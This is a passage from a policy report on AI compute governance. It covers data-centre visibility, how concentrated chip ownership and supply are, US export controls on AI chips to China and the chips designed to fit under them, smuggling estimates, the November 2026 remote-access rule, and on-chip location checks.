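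Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how much an outsider can learn about one of these sites. Satellite images from February 2025 show SpaceXAI clearing land in Memphis. By September the company had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, and gas turbines stood just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the site's capacity from its cooling equipment, and the chip numbers in a SpaceX stock-market filing were consistent with their estimates. By June 2026 the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which had cost about $35.8 billion.

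The first 278,000 of these were running less than eight months after land clearing began, which is less time than most governments take to write a regulation. Still, a regulator with access to the same images would have had months of warning before the site opened.

Better chips also make a fixed amount of compute easier to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. The leading sites therefore get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year. In September 2024 the largest site in the world was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same capacity would need about 85 megawatts, less than the roughly 100 at which Epoch AI starts tracking a site in the United States. In about a month, a site of that size could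 perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the California and New York laws begin to apply.

A government's search thus gets easier each year if it worries about whoever is furthest ahead, because the largest sites keep getting larger, but harder if it worries about everyone above a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's tracking shows that each further percentage point of computing power takes more sites to cover. In late 2025 it tracked 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44%. The average site held 1.2% of the total on the first list and 0.5% on the second.

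### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A regulator with authority over these five American companies could cover most of the world's AI hardware.

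The hardware is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Chinese companies' estimated share of ownership is lower, at just over 5%, because it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's ownership share to 8 or 9%, close to the 10% based on location. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

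Use is less concentrated than ownership. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest ran advertising systems, smaller developers' models and other work. Use may become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their joint share would rise from about 20% to about 80% in five years.

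The amount of compute owned outside the five largest owners has grown even as its share of the world's stock has fallen. That share fell from 37% to 29% in less than two years, but the stock grew from perhaps 2 or 3 million H100-equivalents to about 20 million, so the compute that others owned rose from around 1 million to 5.8 million. If the stock triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, the amount others own will keep growing unless the five companies own 90% of the stock by the end of the year.

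Those 5.8 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 58 clusters of 100,000, each matching the most powerful site in September 2024. They are more scattered than that, and some belong to owners that are easy to find. Chinese companies hold about a million, and xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 at the end of 2025. The rest matter little for a rule about the largest training runs, but a good deal for a rule meant to keep a given capability away from everyone.

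### Custom chips

Some of the largest buyers now design their own chips, which weakens Nvidia's hold on the market. Google owns more AI compute than any other company because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 more in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

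Custom chips increase the number of companies that design processors, but not the number that manufacture them. TSMC makes the processors for Google and Amazon as well as for Nvidia, and the memory comes from the same three suppliers. A rule that applies to factories or memory makers therefore covers custom chips too, whereas one that relies on Nvidia's sales records covers fewer chips each year. Google makes no sale to an outside customer when it installs its own TPUs.

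### China's own supply

China is trying to build a supply chain that foreign governments cannot cut off. A complete one would weaken outside control more than custom chips would. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce only about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and on paper its main 2026 chip is roughly a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300.

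A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many fast chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use slower memory, and most of the others will depend on a dwindling stockpile of Samsung's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will increase its capacity for advanced wafers from 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 a month in 2027. It estimates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month to make millions of processor dies. This more optimistic view of China's processors is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, because spare processor capacity does not relieve a memory shortage.

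The memory shortage should ease. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the world market for all working memory from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

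Less efficient chips also need bigger sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. It uses about 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the developer DeepSeek plans a site of roughly one gigawatt in the same region, probably with Huawei chips. With the chips used at Horinger, the DeepSeek site would hold just under half a million H100-equivalents. Newer chips would raise that number, but the site will be easy to see from space either way.

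A Chinese supply chain would also be concentrated in a few companies, so China's government could control it much as the United States and its allies control theirs. With two such supply chains, rules covering all leading hardware would need agreement from both sides, because neither could enforce them alone.

### Dependence on the suppliers

Concentration also gives the companies power over the regulator. If a government halted TSMC, most makers of phones, cars and computers would suffer along with AI developers, whereas if it halted one of 20 chipmakers, the other 19 could fill the orders. The more a country depends on a company, the less credibly it can threaten a complete stop, which leaves the regulator with milder penalties.

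The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but there is clearly more money at stake now. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. Memory is so scarce that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres and their equipment came to 1.4% of US output. Supercomputer makers won large increases in export limits in the 1990s with little money at stake, while today's suppliers have much more to lose from a strict rule and more money to oppose it.

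Regulators also depend on the companies for information. GAO was able to show that the 2001 server forecast was wrong by calling the ten companies concerned, but a regulator who doubts what ASML says about its machines has no other maker of EUV equipment to call. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power in government among the risks of governing compute, and recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules.

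### Growth as a cause

Better chips and higher spending affect concentration differently. Better chips cause concentration among manufacturers because each generation needs a costlier factory. But this reduces the number of makers only if the cost of staying at the leading edge rises faster than the market. Suppose that each maker has to invest F dollars a year to keep up, that the market for leading-edge chips brings in R dollars a year, and that makers can invest a share s of their revenue. The market can then support at most

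n = s × R / F

companies. If F follows Rock's law, it rises 19% a year. When R grows more slowly than that, n falls. When R grows faster, as it does now, n can rise. The revenue of the ten largest contract chipmakers went up 11.5% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, which would be about 55% over a year. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that demand for AI gave chipmakers a new reason to pay for further progress after the old economics of Moore's law had weakened.

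Intel's return to the leading edge in 2026 fits the formula, though one company is weak evidence. The formula also gives only an upper limit. TSMC still takes most of the revenue, and Samsung's share fell in the same quarter. ASML's monopoly has more to do with its history. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only ASML succeeded. Growth has made its machines indispensable and raised the cost of catching up, but it did not determine which company would succeed.

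Higher spending reduces concentration among suppliers in other ways too. A company can justify designing its own chips only if it will use very large numbers of them, as Google and Amazon do. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, as Samsung's share more than doubled.

Higher spending, by contrast, concentrates the ownership of chips. Few companies can pay $36 billion for a single site, and the five largest owners gained share while the world's stock was growing fastest. If spending levelled off, smaller buyers would find it easier to keep up. If chips stopped improving, manufacturers who are now behind could catch up. A policy that slowed chip progress would therefore gradually weaken the concentration of supply that makes it enforceable.

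## Whether export controls bite harder when hardware improves quickly

If a government stops a country from buying the newest chips, that country has to make do with older ones until it can smuggle, rent or build something better. How much this costs depends on how fast chips improve. Suppose that computing power at the frontier multiplies by g each year and that export controls hold the country L years behind. The frontier then has G times as much computing power, where

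G = g^L

If computing power grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, the pace of Moore's law, a country two years behind the frontier has half the frontier's computing power. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity sold, a country with the same lag has less than a sixth.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Gap with a two-year lag | Gap with a four-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
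| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 2× | 4× |
| Performance per AI chip | 1.6× | 2.6× | 6.6× |
| AI capacity sold per quarter | 2.5× | 6.3× | 39× |
| Largest AI data centre | 3.3× | 11× | 119× |

The Soviet Union's computer industry is an early example. In about 1972 it began producing copies of IBM's System/360 computers, seven years after IBM delivered the first ones, and by then IBM was selling their successor. A seven-year lag means a 15% gap in a technology that improves by 2% a year, but an 11-fold gap at the pace of Moore's law. Western export controls were only one cause of the Soviet lag, since Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components.

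The formula describes a country that stays a constant number of years behind, such as one that can always get two-year-old chips. A country held at a fixed level of performance falls a year further behind every year. If its performance gap starts at G0, it is G0 × g^t after t years. An export limit that nobody revises therefore becomes stricter over time, as long as the country has no other source of chips. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s instead went out of date, because ordinary computers had reached them.

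### Chip limits and chips built to fit them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing China's military modernisation. A chip needed a licence if its performance rating was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rating, now called total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

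TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bit length keeps the same TPP. This avoids one weakness of the older MTOPS measure, in which short-number instructions inflated ratings.

Nvidia responded by slowing both chips' links but not their arithmetic, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, kept the TPP limit of 4,800, and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that this measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted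 one. A second, lower set of limits began at a TPP of 1,600 or 2,400, depending on density.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have brought it under the rule. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

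Hardware growth forced none of these changes. The 2023 revision responded to how a manufacturer had designed its chips, and the government reversed its decision on the H20 within three months even though the chip hadn't changed. Growth did push one product over the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in October 2022, had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia later made a slightly slower version for China.

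The limit has stayed at a TPP of 4,800 for four years, while the best chips have risen further above it. The H100 had 3.3 times the limit in 2022, and Nvidia's B300 of 2025, with a TPP of 54,000, has 11 times the limit. If TPP grows 1.6-fold a year, the best chip of 2028 would have 46 times the limit.

Even so, the limit is too low by the test that the Stanford researchers proposed in 1995, because China can already make faster chips on its own. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. The limit still matters because China can make so few of these chips. An AI developer needs tens of thousands of them, whereas a weapons laboratory in the 1990s might have needed one powerful machine. A control can therefore work by restricting quantity even after the buyer has learned to make the product.

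### The diffusion rule and the return of the H200

Limits on individual chips did not stop Chinese customers from using chips exported to other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for exports of such chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), buyers in 18 allied countries were exempt, those in many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and those in the most sensitive countries could expect refusal. Any single customer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s.

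The growth of data centres abroad was a reason to limit total exports as well as individual chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule for political reasons. It announced in May 2025, a few days before the rule would have taken effect, that it would not enforce it, and did not replace it for 18 months.

In January 2026 the United States government began to consider licences case by case for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Exporters had to show that these sales would not come at the expense of American buyers and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Congress was meanwhile growing more interested in restricting remote access to such chips, so the United States was sending mixed signals about its aims.

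The decision to allow H200 exports to China was political, but hardware growth made it easier. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 of 2022, with more memory, and by January 2026 the B300 had 3.4 times its total processing performance. The government could therefore release the H200 and still withhold the best chips. In effect, it moved from holding China at a fixed level towards holding it about three years behind. To maintain that lag, the government would have to keep raising the limit, and on the same schedule it would release the B200 in about 2028.

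A chip that is old in the United States can still be a large gain for China. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* says the H200 outperforms anything Chinese companies can make. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The US government licensed almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Romanian news article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. If most of them were H200s, they had about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026.

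Many of the H200 chips bound for China never arrived. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. The sales needed approval from the importing government as well as the exporting one, and Beijing had its own reasons to refuse.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the customer receives no hardware. On 16 November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict the practice. The rule took effect three days later and also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

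The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Separate data centres count as one if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between sites. The rule does not apply to chips used only to recommend products or content, for example in online shops. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent chips.

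Some of the rule's provisions concern hardware rather than rental. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter files monthly reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own advanced chips made in foreign factories.

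Hardware growth made renting more valuable by widening the gap between the chips a company may buy and the best ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had projected that the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. But the practice had been common for years, and the government acted when it did because of politics. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* recounts that the Commerce Department was under pressure over chips diverted to China, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

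Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and that Congress has not done so.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. The table extends the hardware calculations in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) back to the A100.

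| Chip | First sold | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so four racks exceed the threshold. If total processing performance (TPP) per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, about 21 of the best chips of 2030 combined will exceed it.

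By the standards of AI developers, 758 H100s is very little computing power. The largest data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is about 2,000 times as big. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A threshold this low makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent a moderate amount from each of several unconnected operators, but it also covers many customers who could not train a frontier model.

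Because the threshold is fixed, it becomes stricter for everyone who obeys it. It equals 0.05% of the largest site today and will equal about 0.02% when sites of 3.5 million H100-equivalents open around the start of 2028. A Chinese company that stays below it can switch to better rented chips only by renting fewer of them, while its competitors elsewhere can rent chips that are better and also rent more of them.

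The cost of crossing the threshold also falls. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so 223 of them cost about $9 million. If price-performance keeps rising by 49% a year, the same TPP will cost about $1.2 million in 2031. By then the rule could apply to a Chinese retailer that rents chips to run its customer service.

ChinaTalk reports that the bureau expects about 100 additional licence applications a year, and officials will judge each one individually. How fast that number rises depends on how many customers are just below the threshold. Suppose that halving the threshold would double the number of customers above it. The number above a fixed threshold then grows as fast as the typical customer's computing power. If customers' budgets stay the same, 100 applications a year become about 330 after three years. If their computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they become about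 1,560. Refusals would presumably discourage many applicants, but somebody would still have to find out who was renting what.

Most of that work falls on companies. A chip seller must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, to show that it did not knowingly break the rule. If the data centre will not provide this information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew. The data centre's operator is also liable, even if it did not import the chips, because changing how it uses them counts as a new transfer. Operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The threshold is easy to calculate, but it is hard to attribute a customer's use to a parent company that may sit behind several intermediaries.

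A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid some of this. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. A tenfold gap in a stock that triples every year is a lag of 2.1 years, and the lag would stay constant without further legislation. But officials would have to know how much computing power China has, and estimates of the smuggled part alone differ by more than a factor of five. ChinaTalk objects that totals matter less than how many good chips one developer can bring together.

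### How far behind China is

The hardware evidence fits the compounding gap well. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years and will until at least 2030. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, close to the 6.6-fold gap that four years of 1.6-fold annual growth would produce. Nvidia's next generation is a larger improvement than usual, so Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, although the lag in years hardly changes.

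Huawei's Horinger data centre shows the same pattern for whole sites. In a satellite study, Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. In August 2026 it was slightly smaller than the world's largest site of September 2024, which puts it about two years behind. At 3.3-fold growth per year, a two-year lag produces an 11-fold gap; the measured gap was 14-fold. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be only 4% of the computing power of the largest sites due at that time.

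The shortage also makes computing power more expensive. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while the first 1.1 million at Colossus 2 cost about $33,000 each. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, electricity does not hold Huawei back, even though its chips need more of it for the same work. Some Chinese companies have built large clusters from smuggled Nvidia chips, so Horinger is not the limit of what China can assemble.

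Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth when smuggled and rented chips are included. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress estimates that 4.6 million H100-equivalents are available to China in 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027. That would be 1.9-fold growth in a year, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025. About 65% of the 2027 total would have been American-designed chips.

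It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably own fewer chips even in a free market. But much of Huawei's lag in chip performance is due to export controls on chipmaking machines, which keep SMIC at about half the transistor density of TSMC.

Capability has not followed hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The formula can be turned round to give the lag that a gap implies:

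L = ln G / ln g

A 16-fold gap would then mean a lag of three years if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, or 1.7 years at the fivefold rate of the largest training runs. The actual lag is about half a year, a third of either estimate or less. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, which here means training models on the answers of American ones. Open research also helps, because anyone can use the methods that leading developers publish. A compute gap therefore delays a country's AI much less than the size of the gap suggests, so long as the country can learn from whoever is ahead.

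The November rule will test this further. ChinaTalk estimates that a fifth of China's AI computing power came from abroad, while Hutong Research, an advisory firm quoted by The Straits Times, puts the share at about 30%. If the rule stopped all computing power from abroad, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of the projected 8.8 million. That 1.47-fold reduction equals five months of progress at 2.5-fold annual growth, close to the six months in ChinaTalk's title.

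The first reactions also suggest this, though they are only weeks old. Tencent's president said that its next model could take longer, and Alibaba's chief executive said that the company might scale back its data centre plans. A person familiar with the developer Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Companies may exaggerate the damage to get the rule relaxed, or play it down to reassure investors. Much also depends on enforcement, which is uncertain according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Mint adds that the rule could set off a rush to smuggle into China the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent.

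### How much gets through

At Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, smuggled chips would provide about a third of the computing power in China. At the top of Epoch's range, they would provide most of it. A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated 452,000, but the two ranges overlap widely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and fewer if many of the chips are older. The paper also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server shipments in trade statistics for 2026.

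Faster chips make smuggling more worthwhile. Epoch AI's median estimates show the number of smuggled chips rising by two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their total computing power grew faster, tripling from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, because smugglers had switched to newer models. A customs service that kept the number of smuggled chips constant would still let through more computing power every year. Buyers will also pay more for an illegal chip the further it outperforms the legal ones, and resellers in China have charged up to twice the normal price.

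Even so, smuggling has not kept up with growth in the world's stock of computing hardware. In 2025, smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents, while manufacturers added about 13 million to that stock.

### Domestic chips and better methods

The main objection to the controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia had 55% of China's market for AI chips in 2025, according to The Straits Times, and Huawei could win the orders that Nvidia cannot fill. Huawei is set to make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. It also says the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI models, will be available in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. An unnamed adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the controls gave China "a window period to grow ourselves".

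A chip industry needs manufacturing capacity as well as demand, though. SMIC already runs at 98% of its capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. As long as the controls on manufacturing equipment and memory hold, additional orders lengthen the queue more than they increase output. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11%. The objection is stronger over a longer period. Selling China chips but not the machines to make them would weaken Huawei's market at home, while the present policy guarantees Huawei that market for as long as the policy lasts.

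Huawei's chips are also closer to Nvidia's for some work than their speed suggests. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two chips can move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the controls probably hamper training new models more than using existing ones. Huawei's less mature software also makes training harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

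Scarcity has also led Chinese developers to economise. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites the view that export restrictions and tighter financing made them concentrate on efficient models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that limited access to computing power was one reason China was putting more effort into efficiency and the practical use of AI than into the largest models.

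If methods improve threefold a year, a country whose hardware did not improve could make up a 16-fold shortage in 2.5 years, since ln 16 / ln 3 is 2.5. It would then match what its rival can do now, but the rival would have had the same 2.5 years to improve. A better method narrows the gap only while the leading country lacks it. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so American companies can study them and copy the methods that save computation. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods save more computation in larger training runs, a shared method helps the country with more chips more than it helps the other.

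DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Leading Chinese developers have so far relied on Nvidia for the most demanding stages of training, so a V5 close to the frontier would be the first strong evidence that China can build such models without American chips.

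## Whether regulators also gain from new hardware

Governments use export rules to control who may buy chips. A government with power over chipmakers could also require new chips to include certain features, such as a means of checking where a chip is or how much work it has done. Chips that buyers already own would lack these features, so the requirement would cover most of the world's computing power only once new chips supplied more of it than old ones. Faster growth in chip sales would bring that point sooner.

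### How soon new chips outweigh old ones

Suppose that the computing power sold each year grows by a factor of g. The total ever sold then grows by the same factor, so the total of n years ago was g^(−n) of today's. Buyers acquired the rest later, and its share is

share sold in the last n years = 1 − g^(−n)

| Growth in yearly sales | Sold in the last year | Last two years | Last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
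| 1.41× (pace of Moore's law) | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 2.5× (AI chips since 2024) | 60% | 84% | 94% |

The formula also applies to future sales. If a duty on all new chips began today and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips under the duty would make up 84% of the total after two years. If sales grew at the pace of Moore's law, reaching that share would take a little over five years.

The total includes chips that their owners have since scrapped. If chips last L years, dividing the share from the last year by 1 − g^(−L) corrects for this. With a four-year life, that share rises only from 60% to 62% at 2.5-fold growth, but from 29% to 39% at the pace of Moore's law. If sales stopped growing, a duty would spread only as old chips wore out. With a five-year life, it would cover another fifth of the stock each year.

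Nvidia's recent history shows how quickly a new generation of chips can overtake the old one. Epoch AI estimates that the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, provided 87% of the computing power in Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022. Two years later it provided 21%, and the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, provided 77%. The total had grown about 4.6-fold. That growth alone means 78% of the total was less than two years old, and nearly all of the new computing power came from Hopper chips. If Nvidia had built a feature into every Hopper chip, chips with that feature would have provided three-quarters of the total within about two years.

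The first year was slower because Nvidia kept selling the older design. Hopper's share rose from 3% in early 2023 to 33% at the end of that year. A law that applied to every chip sold after a certain date would avoid this delay, but only if chipmakers could add the feature to designs already in production.

### Old chips in service

People in the industry disagree about how long an AI chip stays useful. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed about six years for chips and servers, according to the South China Morning Post. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, while Epoch AI thinks three to six is likely. The investor Michael Burry has accused technology companies of inflating their profits by writing off chips too slowly, according to Fortune (2025). This dispute is about how long a chip is profitable to run, but regulators have to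 consider how long it works, which can be much longer. A buyer who wants chips for a prohibited use may keep running old ones despite a high electricity bill.

There is better evidence for the most demanding work. Epoch AI looked at which chips developers had used to train models that were among the ten largest by training computation when released. Five chip designs that had appeared since Nvidia's V100 had already dropped out of such use. For these designs, the median time from a chip's release to that of the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and the method slightly overstates how long chips stay in use because developers publish a model weeks or months after training it.

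The chips at the largest sites also change more slowly than the total installed stock. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in December 2025, Hopper chips provided just over half as much installed computing power as the newer Blackwell chips. Yet 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on Hopper. A requirement that applied only to Blackwell and later chips would have covered most of the two generations' combined computing power, but few of the sites a regulator would most want to see.

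The total computing power of old chips can also hold steady or grow while their share falls. Ampere's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 87% to 21%, but its total rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 operations per second. Someone who gathered 1% of those chips in one place and ran them at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about five weeks. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a developer could use an old cluster in three years' time to train a model that would take 27 such clusters today.

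Hardware replacement therefore helps a regulator who wants to monitor the frontier, though the last unmarked designs may take about four years to drop out. It helps much less with a rule meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, because the exempt chips may be enough to provide that capability until they break. At 2.5-fold annual growth, each year that a government waits also multiplies the exempt stock by 2.5.

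### What a chip could report

In a 2026 study, Ansari sorted 20 hardware control mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table shows the ratings for the controls that could be built into chips.

| Control | What it would tell a regulator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
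| Location check in software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing security features | Whether a chip and its basic software are genuine | Near-term |
| Attestation of the work done | Which model or data a chip processed | Requires R&D |
| Meter on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licence | Whether the chip still has permission to run | Requires R&D |

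A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal can travel at most 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in mainland China. A cheater could delay the reply but not speed it up. Real networks are slower than light, so even a chip in a permitted place needs a server fairly near it to answer in time. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key, so the check would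 not require new chips.

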